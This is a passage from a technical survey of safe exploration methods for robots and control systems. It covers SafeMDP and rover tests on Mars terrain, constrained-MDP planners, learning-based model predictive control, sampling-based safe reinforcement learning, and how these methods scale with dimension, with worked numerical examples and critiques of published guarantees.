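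The user can instead certify that the system enters a small set around the resting point and stays there. In the example, this set runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The theorem of Li and colleagues has this form and requires V to decrease between two levels, c₁ < c₂. Every motion that starts within the outer level set then enters the inner one in finite time and stays there. In discrete time, the user must also check that no single step can jump out of the inner set. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) likewise allows V to increase only within a small ball around the resting point.

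Li and colleagues also chose this form for a reason that applies even without noise. A trained V is rarely exactly zero at the resting point, and its decrease becomes too small to verify nearby. Most verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the point, ranging from about 0.01 in some tools to a millionth for Yarbrough and colleagues. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that they have therefore not proved convergence to the point itself. The omission can also hide a fault in the controller. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods trained controllers that did not hold the system still at the intended resting point, so their convergence guarantees were unsound.

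If the disturbances are Gaussian, even the weaker guarantee fails, because a large enough gust will eventually push the example system out of any bounded set. The user then has to specify a probability of staying inside the set over a fixed time. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead certifies the probability that the system converges to its resting point from a given start. This suits a system whose noise vanishes at the resting point, but not a drone hovering in wind.

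## Exploring a Markov decision process without getting stuck

A Lyapunov function shows that a machine can return to its resting point. A rover that maps unknown ground has no resting point, but it must also be able to get back from wherever it goes. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and, in most cases, a reward. For the rover, the states are squares on a map and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares.

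SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, because a user can switch to it directly. A rover has to drive through the squares in between, so even if a square is safe, the rover can't safely visit it without a safe route in and out.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, required the agent to have a way back, so their method computes a return policy as well as an exploration policy. They assumed nothing about how safety varies between states, so finding that one state is safe gives no evidence about its neighbors. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeMDP, which keeps the requirement to return and adds a GP that predicts the safety of unvisited states.

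### Certified, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP assumes that the user knows where every action leads and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Only the safety value of each state is unknown, and it must not fall below h. The algorithm certifies states with SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, starting from states the rover is already allowed to visit. A certified state joins the allowed set only if it meets two more conditions:

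- Reachable: a single move from an allowed state leads to it.
- Returnable: some route from it leads back to an allowed state through certified states only.

The route back can be any length. Kim and colleagues note that other algorithms, such as GoOSE, also let the rover take several steps to reach a new state.

Suppose a rover starts at A and can drive around two one-way loops, A→B→C→A and A→D→E→A. The threshold is 0, L is 1, and tests at A have raised the lower limit there to 0.5.

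| State | Distance from A | 0.5 minus distance | Certified? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes | yes, the way back is through C |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | yes | not yet, it is two moves from A |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | yes | no, the only way out is through E |
| E | 0.6 | −0.1 | no | no |

D has the largest safety margin of the four, but SafeMDP excludes it. One reviewer, in the NIPS conference's published reviews of SafeMDP (2016), asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return. At D the rover would be unharmed, but it could never move again without risking E. If the rover instead drives to C and tests there raise C's lower limit to 0.5, it can certify E from a distance of 0.4. D then has a certified way back, so SafeMDP allows it.

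### What SafeMDP guarantees

Like StageOpt in its first stage, SafeMDP measures at the most uncertain expander in the allowed set each time. The rover drives there by the shortest safe route.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the rover's path is safe. The rover may also eventually visit every state it could reach, and return from, if it knew the safety values to within ε. The theorem requires the same assumptions as SafeOpt's, plus a route within the seed set between any two seed states. A seed set with a single square where the rover can stay put meets this last requirement.

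The bound on the number of measurements is almost identical to SafeOpt's t* and just as pessimistic. It also doesn't count the driving, although the rover may have to cross the whole allowed region between two measurements.

The rover is guaranteed a way back only if certificates never lapse. In theory they don't, because SafeMDP intersects its confidence bands as SafeOpt does. But in their experiment, Turchetta and his co-authors used only the current band, so certificates could lapse. If C lost its certificate while the rover was at B, the rover would be stuck, even though it had a certified way back when it set out.

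### The Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a height map of Mars made from orbit at one-metre resolution. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The slope limit of 25°, also used in the later GoOSE test, allowed the rover to climb 0.47 metres per one-metre move.

The GP modelled the heights with a Matérn kernel, a length scale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres. The noise in the height readings had a standard deviation of 0.075 metres. The team compared the full algorithm with versions that lacked one part, and with random driving. Each run lasted 525 rounds or until the first unsafe move.

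| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No preference for expanders | No unsafe move, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe route to its next target |
| No slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe move |
| Random driving | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

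The test shows that the slope limit and the return condition each prevent a different kind of failure. It covers only one area, so it is weak evidence of how often SafeMDP fails. The team also set β² to 2, so the band extended only 1.41 standard deviations each way. Even if the GP describes the terrain perfectly, a move that only just passes the slope check has an 8% chance of being steeper than 25°. The rover's real limit was five degrees higher, which provided some protection beyond what the theorem covers.

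The length scale is another weak point. Turchetta and colleagues write that they had to tune the kernel to get both safety and satisfactory exploration on a one-metre grid. A NIPS reviewer asked how anyone could tune it before knowing the terrain.

### Collecting a reward as well

SafeMDP's only goal is exploration. A real rover has scientific targets and should not spend weeks certifying ground it has no reason to visit. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) used a second GP to predict the reward in each state. The GoOSE comparison later included this algorithm, called SEO.

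The algorithm sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain. It then makes two plans, an optimistic one that treats uncertain states as safe and a pessimistic one that treats them as unsafe. Suppose the rover can go left or right. In the pessimistic plan, left is worth 10 and right is worth 6. In the optimistic plan, left is worth 10 and right is worth 20. With equal weight on the two plans, left scores 10 and right scores 13, so the rover goes right, where it may discover a safe route to a large reward. It still enters only states it has classified as safe.

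Wachi and colleagues tested this on two Martian maps. One covered 40 by 30 metres, and the other covered 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres, in steps of 25 metres, near Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site. The rover earned a reward only inside a region of scientific interest.

| Method | Reward, first map | Reward, second map |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
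| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP does badly here because it ignores the reward. On the second map, knowing the safe states in advance would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78. Nearly all of the shortfall came from not knowing where the region of interest was, so exploring safety better could have gained little. On 100 random maps, the new algorithm earned 77% of the reward a fully informed rover would have earned, compared with 74% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method. That lead is small next to the variation of about 20 percentage points between runs.

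By the paper's theorem, the planned value eventually comes close to the same weighted mix of the best optimistic and pessimistic values. This does not guarantee that the rover comes close to the best reward it could safely earn. In later tests, the algorithm sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region enough.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a guarantee of that kind by separating the two tasks, as StageOpt does. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the allowed region as SafeMDP does, then maximizes the reward. With high probability, after a limited number of steps, its policy is close to the best one for the safely reachable region. The shortfall, as a share of the largest possible total reward, is at most δ plus a term for the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

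The bound on the number of steps includes the steps spent driving between states, because it multiplies a SafeMDP-style bound by the MDP's diameter, which measures how long it can take to get from one state to another. If even one state on the map has no exit, the diameter is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

Exploring everything first wastes time, so Wachi and Sui added a test for stopping early. The computer assigns the lowest plausible rewards to states inside the allowed region and the highest plausible rewards to states outside it that might be safe. If the best plan still stays inside, exploring safety further cannot improve the result. A more practical variant weights each outside state by its probability of being safe. Like the original test, it does not affect safety, and it stops sooner, but it loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

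On a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, SNO-MDP earned 49% of the fully informed reward without early stopping, 78% with the provable stopping test and 81% with the practical one. The 2018 algorithm earned 59%, so the two-stage approach did better only when it could stop exploring early. None of the algorithms made an unsafe move, either here or in a second test on artificial maps. In the second test, however, the rover could measure the safety of neighbouring squares before entering them, which makes the task much easier.

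The confidence band in the 2020 paper contains an error. Wachi and Sui take the multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan but use its square root as the number of standard deviations, whereas the original result uses the multiplier itself. With B = 1, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives 2.3 standard deviations instead of the 5.2 that the safety theorem needs. In their experiments, Wachi and Sui used neither formula and fixed the safety band at 1.41 standard deviations.

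### Cliffs and soft sand

All these algorithms infer the safety of the next square from the squares around it. This works well on smooth terrain, but not when a hazard begins abruptly. Suppose the rover has exact height readings of 0 for its own square and the one behind it. With the kernel from the SafeMDP test, the predicted height of the next square is also 0, with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. The band of 1.41 standard deviations allows for a climb of 0.28 metres, which is under the limit, so the move counts as safe. If a two-metre rock face stands there, it is ten standard deviations above the prediction. More readings on the flat ground would only narrow the band around the wrong height.

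A NIPS reviewer made the same objection about the Lipschitz constant, which is infinite wherever a robot can hit an obstacle. Wachi and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not focus on hazards such as rocks and cliffs. A rover therefore needs a camera or another sensor to detect these from a distance, and the GP can handle the gradual changes between them.

A safety function can also leave out a danger. In the SafeMDP test, only climbing could be unsafe, so a drop of any depth counted as safe. The return condition keeps the rover from driving into a pit that it can't climb out of, but it would not prevent a drive off a cliff if a gentle path led back up.

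Soft sand can be level, so height readings can't reveal it, and the rover can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still sink. The user could also measure wheel slip and use it as a second safety function. Wachi and colleagues expect slip to be similar at places a metre apart, which is plausible within a patch of sand but not at its edge.

### When moves go wrong

SafeMDP and both of Wachi's methods also assume that a move always ends in the intended square. A rover that slips into a neighbouring square on 1% of its moves will slip about ten times in 1,000 moves, and the failure probability δ does not cover these slips.

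No GP is needed if the user already knows which states are unsafe and how likely each outcome is. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) compute a set of safe strategies before exploration begins and let the agent learn unknown costs while it follows them.

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) treat the harder case in which the outcome probabilities are known but the safety values are not. They let the agent enter a state only if it can return from there with probability 1. This requires each state on the way back to have an action that might make progress and cannot take the agent out of the returnable set. The agent may have to repeat an action. One that succeeds 35% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was takes 2.9 attempts on average.

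Similarly, every possible outcome of a move on the way out must be returnable. In the example with two loops, suppose that the move from A to B ends at D 10% of the time. D has no certified exit, so the rover may not attempt the move, even though B is safe and has a way back. The rover can then never reach C to certify E, so its exploration ends at A.

Shinde's team ran 80 simulations on eight maps with extreme noise. A move went to the intended square 35% of the time and otherwise to one of the two diagonal neighbours. They compared their method with a version of GoOSE that ignores the noise when planning but checks the intended next square before each move.

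| Method | Reached the goal | Safety violations | Average number of states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

Even if the 80 runs were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The algorithm was also given the correct probabilities, which a real rover would have to estimate. If the user leaves out a rare outcome, the guarantee no longer applies.

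The same team adapted the method to continuous positions, but had to drop the return condition. Over 425 runs, the violation rate was 6.8%, compared with 49.8% for the adapted GoOSE. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters. In another variant, the program narrowed the confidence band by 1% each time it ran out of targets. The rover then reached its goal in 88% of runs instead of 70%, but violations rose to 9.9%. This trade-off may be acceptable in a warehouse, but the original δ no longer holds because the program relaxes its safety test whenever it gets stuck.

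They also simulated a robot arm that had to push unknown objects aside without tipping them over. The true outcome probabilities were unknown, so they tried two guesses for the amount of randomness. With the lower guess, the arm reached its goal in 45 of 55 runs and broke the safety limit in two. With the higher guess, it reached the goal in 42 runs and never broke the limit. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to show which guess was adequate. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) addresses how to learn the random dynamics themselves.

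### Several agents

A team of rovers can pool its measurements, so one rover's reading may show that another's way back is safe. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat et al., 2022) introduced SafeMaC, in which several agents spread out to cover the most valuable parts of an area without entering unsafe places. The agents don't know at first how valuable or safe each place is.

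SafeMaC works much like GoOSE, but with one optimistic goal for each agent. Once all the goals are certified, the agents go to them and measure the value there. Agents may start in safe regions with no certified route between them, so the algorithm plans separately for each connected group of agents.

*Multi-Agent Coverage Control with Transient Behavior Consideration* (2024) extends SafeMaC to account for what the agents do on the way to their goals. The agents follow shortest paths through certified places and collect samples as they travel. They receive new goals only when the number of samples at some place has doubled, which prevents constant changes of direction.

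Agents that share a map can still collide, because the safety value of a place doesn't show whether another agent is about to enter it. A parked rover can also block another rover's certified route back. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2020) argues that when agents plan independently, each one also needs a model of what the others will do.

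## Planning safe experiments with a learned model of the dynamics

A rover can stop on a safe square while its program computes its next action, but a moving car may be within every limit and still be going too fast to avoid the wall ahead. SafeMDP also assumed that the user knows where every action leads, whereas an engineer often has only a rough model of a car or a pendulum. The program then has to predict several steps ahead with a model it is still learning.

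In model predictive control, the program uses its model at each time step to search for the best sequence of, say, ten actions. It applies only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Replanning limits the damage from model errors because every plan starts from the machine's real state. Replanning does not make the machine safe, because a ten-step plan can look perfect and still end with the machine moving at full speed, one step from a wall.

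Control engineers therefore require every plan to end in a terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combined this requirement with a GP model of the dynamics. Its example of a backup is a simple controller that holds a slow car near the centre of its lane.

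### Carrying the uncertainty through a plan

The SafeMPC algorithm represents the next state as f(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the current state and u is the action. As in the work on regions of attraction, f is the engineer's model and g is that model's unknown error, which a GP learns. The user supplies a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant for g, limits on the states and actions, and a terminal set that the machine never leaves under the backup controller.

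The first step of a plan starts from a known state, so the next state lies within βσ of the prediction. The second step could start anywhere in that range, and the program has to allow for all of it. Koller and colleagues enclose the possible states in an ellipsoid and calculate a new ellipsoid for each step. With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval that extends a distance r either side of the predicted state, and each step replaces r with

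|A|r + βσ + L_g r + ½Mr²

A is the slope of the engineer's model, and it stretches or shrinks the interval. βσ is the GP's margin at the centre. The term with L_g, the Lipschitz constant of g, allows for a different model error elsewhere in the interval. M limits how fast the slope of f changes, so the last term covers the curvature of f. With n state variables, the margins form a box. Enclosing it in an ellipsoid of the same proportions multiplies the half-widths by √n, which adds 41% to the margins at every step when there are two variables.

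A plan is admissible if all the ellipsoids stay within the state limits, all the actions stay within the action limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal set.

### How the uncertainty outgrows the terminal set

Take the earlier system that moves from x to 1.2x + u, with actions between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the GP predicts zero error with a margin βσ of 0.02 everywhere, L_g is 0.1, and the terminal set runs from −0.3 to 0.3. The model is linear, so M is zero and each step replaces r with 1.3r + 0.02.

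| Steps in the plan | r at the end | Farthest start with an admissible plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.352 | none |

A longer plan gives the motor more time to bring the system back, so the program can explore farther out. But at seven steps, the interval is wider than the terminal set, and no plan is admissible, even from the resting point. Halving βσ with more data lengthens the longest admissible plan only from six steps to eight, because r still increases by more than 30% at every step.

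The growth is this fast because the plan fixes all its actions in advance, even though the program will see the state before each one. The program can instead plan to correct its actions, subtracting 0.5 times the deviation from the predicted state from the planned action at each step. The slope then falls from 1.2 to 0.7. The L_g term rises slightly because the action now varies too. Each step replaces r with 0.812r + 0.02, so r stays below 0.11 however long the plan is. However, the program has to reserve up to about a quarter of the motor's range for corrections.

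In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the strength of these corrections beforehand, because optimizing it together with the actions seemed numerically difficult and slow. They also derived a second formula for the ellipsoids, which follows the slope of the GP's mean. It needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the computer already has, so the user no longer has to supply L_g.

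### When the program finds no plan

Having an admissible plan at one step does not guarantee that the optimizer will find another at the next. The new plan has to reach one step further into the future and again end in the terminal set, and the optimizer may fail to find such a plan even if one exists. If it fails, SafeMPC follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller, so safety does not depend on finding a new plan at every step.

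This leads to the 2018 theorem. If the machine starts in the terminal set and the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ it stays within all its limits for as long as it runs. Many other GP-based planners instead limit the risk at each time step separately.

The 2019 version weakens the requirement on the backup controller. The machine may leave the terminal set under that controller, as long as it never breaks a limit afterwards.

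The theorem does not guarantee that the machine does anything useful. In a common design, one program pursues the task and a separate filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Koller and colleagues give a small example of how this design can fail. A system moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1 per step, and negative numbers are forbidden. It starts at 0, and the reward is 2 at −1 and 1 at 1. The task program tries to move to −1, the filter replaces this action with 0, and the system stays at 0 forever, although moving to 1 would have been safe and earned a reward.

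They therefore plan two trajectories together. The long one pursues the task and is predicted with an ordinary approximate forecast, while the short one returns to the terminal set and is predicted with the strict ellipsoids. Both must start with the same action. Racing a car, for example, requires a long plan to predict its speed after a bend but only a short one for an emergency stop.

### The pendulum tests

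Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated inverted pendulum like the one in the region-of-attraction work, with the same kinds of error in the model. They began with 25 measurements taken under the backup controller. In the first test, the program could place the pendulum in any state from which it had an admissible plan. It took 300 measurements for each plan length from one to five steps.

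With one-step plans, the information gained rose quickly at first and then levelled off, since the plans could only go one step outside the terminal set. Four-step plans collected the most information overall. With five steps, the large uncertainty at the end of the plan made the program too cautious, as in the table above. In a second test, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without being reset, and four steps were again best. Planning a separate task trajectory increased the information gained at every plan length except one step.

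These tests compare ways of learning but do not test the safety theorem. The theorem's formula gives a β of 13 for B = 1, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, but the team used 2. The team also derived the terminal set from the backup controller's true region of attraction, which no user of a real machine would know. The paper reports how much the program learned but gives no failure rate.

### A limit on the number of measurements

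SafeMPC is not guaranteed to eventually explore everything within reach. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for a different problem, in which the user knows the dynamics exactly but not where the machine may go, for example because nobody has mapped the obstacles. A GP models a safety function, which the machine can measure with noise at its current state.

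Like SafeMDP, the program visits only certified states from which it can return to a known safe set. It takes a measurement wherever the confidence band is at least ε wide. By the same information argument as in SafeOpt's proof, the number n of measurements must satisfy

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε²

with the same C as in SafeOpt's theorem. SafeOpt's bound has an extra factor for the number of reachable grid points. On the eleven-point grid, with β = 2 and the same simplified γ as before, removing that factor lowers the figure from about 12,800 to 1,600. More importantly, a finer grid no longer makes the bound worse.

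The proof also holds for any measurement point that is uncertain enough, so a car can measure at a convenient point on its way. In SafeMDP, the rover had to go to the most uncertain expander, even if it was at the other end of the map.

The assumptions are a bounded norm, a product β²γ that grows more slowly than the number of measurements, a safe set to start from, and two regularity conditions on the sets of states the machine can reach. Prajapat and colleagues then build a practical algorithm, SageMPC, which uses a Lipschitz constant to certify more states, explores only what the goal requires, and replans as soon as new data arrive. They prove that it keeps the guarantees and demonstrate it in simulation with a car among unknown obstacles. The proof does not cover errors in the model of the car, so if the road is icier than the model assumes, the car can slide out of a region that the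 GP has correctly certified.

### Sampling the dynamics

Proving both safety and a near-optimal result is harder when the dynamics are unknown. In 2025, As and colleagues proved both for ActSafe, which only explores in its first episodes and then optimizes the reward. In theory, ActSafe accepts a policy only if it would be safe under the worst dynamics within the confidence band. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), finding those worst dynamics is generally intractable, and the heuristics used instead lose the guarantee.

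The 2026 algorithm SBSRL uses a finite sample of possible dynamics instead of the worst case. Before learning starts, it draws M random functions from the GP, each a complete version of the possible dynamics. As data come in, it clips each function to the current confidence band. A policy is acceptable only if its simulated cost stays below a tightened limit under all M functions.

SBSRL treats the real dynamics as fixed, with a known norm bound, whereas *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* assumes that the real function comes from the same distribution as the samples. SBSRL's proof requires only that one of the M functions lie within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. The tightened limit covers the remaining difference.

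The user must also start with a policy that is safe, by some margin, under all dynamics the prior knowledge allows. If the other regularity conditions also hold, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. This guarantee is weaker than SafeMPC's because it limits only the average cost. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth has an expected cost of 10, so it meets a limit of 15.

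The theorem requires a very large number of samples. Suppose there are two state variables, episodes of 50 steps, costs between 0 and 1 per step, random disturbances with standard deviation 0.1, and a starting policy whose expected cost is 5 below the limit. The theorem then requires ζ to be below 0.00014. With B = 1, a kernel of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, M must be more than 600 million, even if the sampled function has to match the real one at only one point. Smaller disturbances require even more samples, because they hide less of the difference between two sets of dynamics.

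SBSRL also explores in a new way, by requiring each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, as measured by the GP, rather than adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it, the algorithm stops and returns the best safe policy it has. A second theorem gives a bound on the number of episodes before this happens, which grows with γ³/ε².

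The simulated tests used two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five runs each. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only under the GP's mean prediction broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

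Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the tested version used 30 samples, replaced the strict limits with fixed penalties, and drew a new random error at every step instead of following complete sampled functions. The team compared three ways of sampling, and only the one that drew new functions after each update exceeded the cart's limit of 1.5. The published averages are consistent with one of its five runs exceeding the limit by about 0.13. Five runs are too few to distinguish the three methods, since even five runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

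### Learning how to stay safe in time

All these methods start from a controller, a policy or a region that the user already trusts. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) use no backup controller in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*. Their GP initially predicts zero for the unknown dynamics, so in their cruise-control example it does not indicate whether a positive input accelerates or brakes the car.

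The user supplies a barrier function b for the safe set. A safety filter looks for the action closest to the one the task calls for, among those that satisfy

db/dt + α(b) ≥ m/2

even at the lower edge of the confidence band. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and m is a positive margin. While the GP is still uncertain, often no action passes. The program then takes the action with the highest upper limit for db/dt, which is the one that might do most to move the machine away from the edge. It holds this action for a short time Δt, measures the result, updates the GP and tries the filter again.

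Instead of relying on a backup, this method assumes that, at every state, some permitted action would achieve db/dt + α(b) ≥ m on the real machine. The user has to know that a safe action exists everywhere, but not which one it is, whereas SafeMPC requires the user to know which actions are safe, but only within the terminal set. In the cruise-control example, b is the gap to the car in front minus 1.8 times the speed, and it is clear even without a model of the car that braking hard enough increases b. For a machine with many joints, finding a valid barrier function without knowing the dynamics could be very difficult.

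The program must also learn faster than the machine can reach the edge. The proof limits the number of measurements N that the filter can need before some action passes at every safe state, and then requires

Δt < m / (2 L_α L_b v N)

where L_α and L_b are the Lipschitz constants of α and b, and v is the highest speed at which the state can change. The printed theorem has the inequality the wrong way round and lacks the factor 2, but the proof needs both. N grows with 1/m², so halving the margin requires sampling about eight times as often.

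Suppose there is one state variable, β = 5, γ = 5, the noise variance is 0.01, and the three remaining constants equal 1. If m = 1, N is about 870 and Δt must be below 0.6 milliseconds. Reducing m to 0.1 raises N to about 87,000 and lowers the limit on Δt to 0.6 microseconds.

Capone and colleagues ran two simulations with Δt = 0.00001 seconds, or up to 100,000 measurements per second. The filter often had no admissible action during about the first six seconds with the car and the first two with a drone, but neither vehicle left its safe set. The team then ran 100 simulations from different starting states at several lower sampling rates. Some failed at the low rates, but fewer than when the program chose its exploratory actions at random.

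The drone result is weak evidence about real drones, because the simulated thrust could accelerate the drone at up to about 1,500 times gravity. The team also fitted the kernel to ten initial measurements, whereas the theorem holds only if a valid kernel and norm bound are known in advance.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed in advance, besides a kernel and norm bound | Does the theorem cover the tested version? | Main computation |
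|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC (Koller and colleagues) | Rough model, terminal set with a backup controller | No, β was set to 2 | One nonlinear optimization per time step |
| SageMPC (Prajapat and colleagues) | Exact dynamics, safe set to return to | The proof covers the algorithm as designed | A new optimal path after each measurement |
| ActSafe | Safe starting policies | No, a heuristic replaces the worst case | Simulations under sampled dynamics |
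| SBSRL | A policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics | No, it used 30 samples and fixed penalties | 30 simulations for each candidate plan |
| Capone and colleagues | Barrier function with a margin, limit on the machine's speed | No, they fitted the kernel to data | A small optimization per step, plus GP updates |

SafeMPC requires little knowledge beyond a controller that already works near the resting point. SageMPC suits a well-understood vehicle in an unmapped place. SBSRL is an option when a limit on average cost is enough and the machine can be reset after each episode. The method of Capone and colleagues is worth considering only if the barrier function is certain and the sensors are very fast.

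Computing time could rule out any of these methods on a real machine, and the published figures are little help in judging whether it would. Neither Koller's team nor Capone's reports a time per step. Koller and colleagues limited the GP to the 150 most informative measurements in their 2019 tests to keep the computing manageable. The SBSRL team reports only that each experiment took under 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics card. Capone's simulations leave the least time for computing. The simulation can pause while the computer works, but on a real drone the program would have to update the GP and choose the next action within ten microseconds.

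## What happens as the number of dimensions grows

The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires hundreds of millions of sampled functions for a machine with two state variables, and a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen. Adding dimensions increases the computation needed to determine which points are certified, the number of trials needed to explore the space, and the work of checking a certificate at every state. More computing power helps with the calculations but not with the trials, which take time on the real machine.

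SafeOpt searches over settings, while a Lyapunov certificate covers states, so the number of dimensions can differ greatly between the two methods. A drone has twelve state variables, but Berkenkamp and his co-authors tuned only two numbers in its controller, so SafeOpt searched two dimensions. Their simulated pendulum had two state variables, but its neural-network controller had about 1,200 weights. SafeOpt could not have tuned that many weights, but the Lyapunov method only had to check the two-dimensional state space.

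*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated arm whose controller computes the activity of 55 muscles from 65 observations, which gives 3,575 weights to tune. A machine with many joints is much easier to tune if an engineer has already reduced its controller to a few gains, but the search can then optimize only those gains.

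### The cost of the grid

With 50 values per setting, a grid has 2,500 points for two settings, 6.25 million for four and about 15.6 billion for six. Storing a lower and an upper limit for every point of the six-dimensional grid takes 250 gigabytes. Finding the expanders is even more demanding, because SafeOpt compares certified points with uncertified ones. If half the grid is certified, there are about 1.6 million pairs to compare in two dimensions and 10 trillion in four.

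A coarser grid can stop the search. With 10,000 points in ten dimensions, each dimension gets only two or three values, at least 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In the eleven-point example, one reading of 0.6 let LoSBO certify settings up to 0.25 away, which would not reach the next point on this grid. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues consider SafeOpt difficult to apply beyond three dimensions. When Wei and colleagues tried SafeOpt in 1,000 dimensions, it never got past its starting points.

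Checking a single point takes little computation in any dimension, because it requires only one GP prediction. An algorithm needs a grid, or some replacement, to find a point worth testing, but it can certify that point without one.

### The number of trials

Suppose every setting in a unit cube is safe and each LoSBO trial certifies every setting within a distance of 0.25 as safe. By volume alone, covering the cube takes at least 6 trials in two dimensions, 793 in six and about 411,000 in ten. An algorithm that expands the certified set in every direction comes close to covering the whole cube, although a search for the best setting doesn't have to.

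A GP can combine information from distant tests, so information gain is a better measure of how much there is to learn. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.2 and noise variance 0.01, 64 tests between 0 and 1 in one dimension can provide about 20 nats of information, because nearby tests give much the same information. A six-dimensional unit cube has 64 corners, all at least five length scales apart. Testing each corner once provides 148 nats, yet the model's predictions near the middle of the cube remain almost as uncertain as before. With B = 1, R = √λ and δ = 0.05, the determinant bound gives a band multiplier β of about 8 in one dimension and 18 in six. A safe search keeps its tests closer together than this, so its β grows more slowly.

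For this kernel, Srinivas and colleagues bound the information gain γ by a constant times (log t)^(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions. At t = 100, (log t)^(d+1) is 21 for d = 1 and about 44,000 for d = 6. But 100 tests in the example can yield at most 231 units of information in total, so the formula describes very long searches and is useless for planning 100 trials. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) derives the tight rate for kernels this smooth, because the earlier lower bound had the wrong leading exponent.

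Adding dimensions does more harm when the kernel is rougher. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) brought the upper bound on γ for Matérn kernels close to the known lower bound. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives the growth rate of γ as t^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where ν measures the kernel's smoothness.

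This rate limits which theorems apply. SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials requires β²γ to grow more slowly than t. Since β² grows in proportion to γ, d must be less than 2ν. The Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for the drone, meets this condition for up to two settings, and the kernel with ν = 5/2 meets it for up to four. On a finite grid, the growth of γ eventually slows and a solution for t* always exists, but with 15.6 billion grid points this takes far too many trials to be practical.

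SBSRL needs γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements. For a Matérn kernel, this requires d < ν, where d now counts both state variables and actions. With ν = 5/2, even a pendulum with two state variables and one action (d = 3) does not meet this condition. The squared-exponential kernel meets it in any dimension, but only because it assumes a much smoother function. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that performance can suffer greatly when a high-dimensional function is also not very smooth.

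### Checking every state

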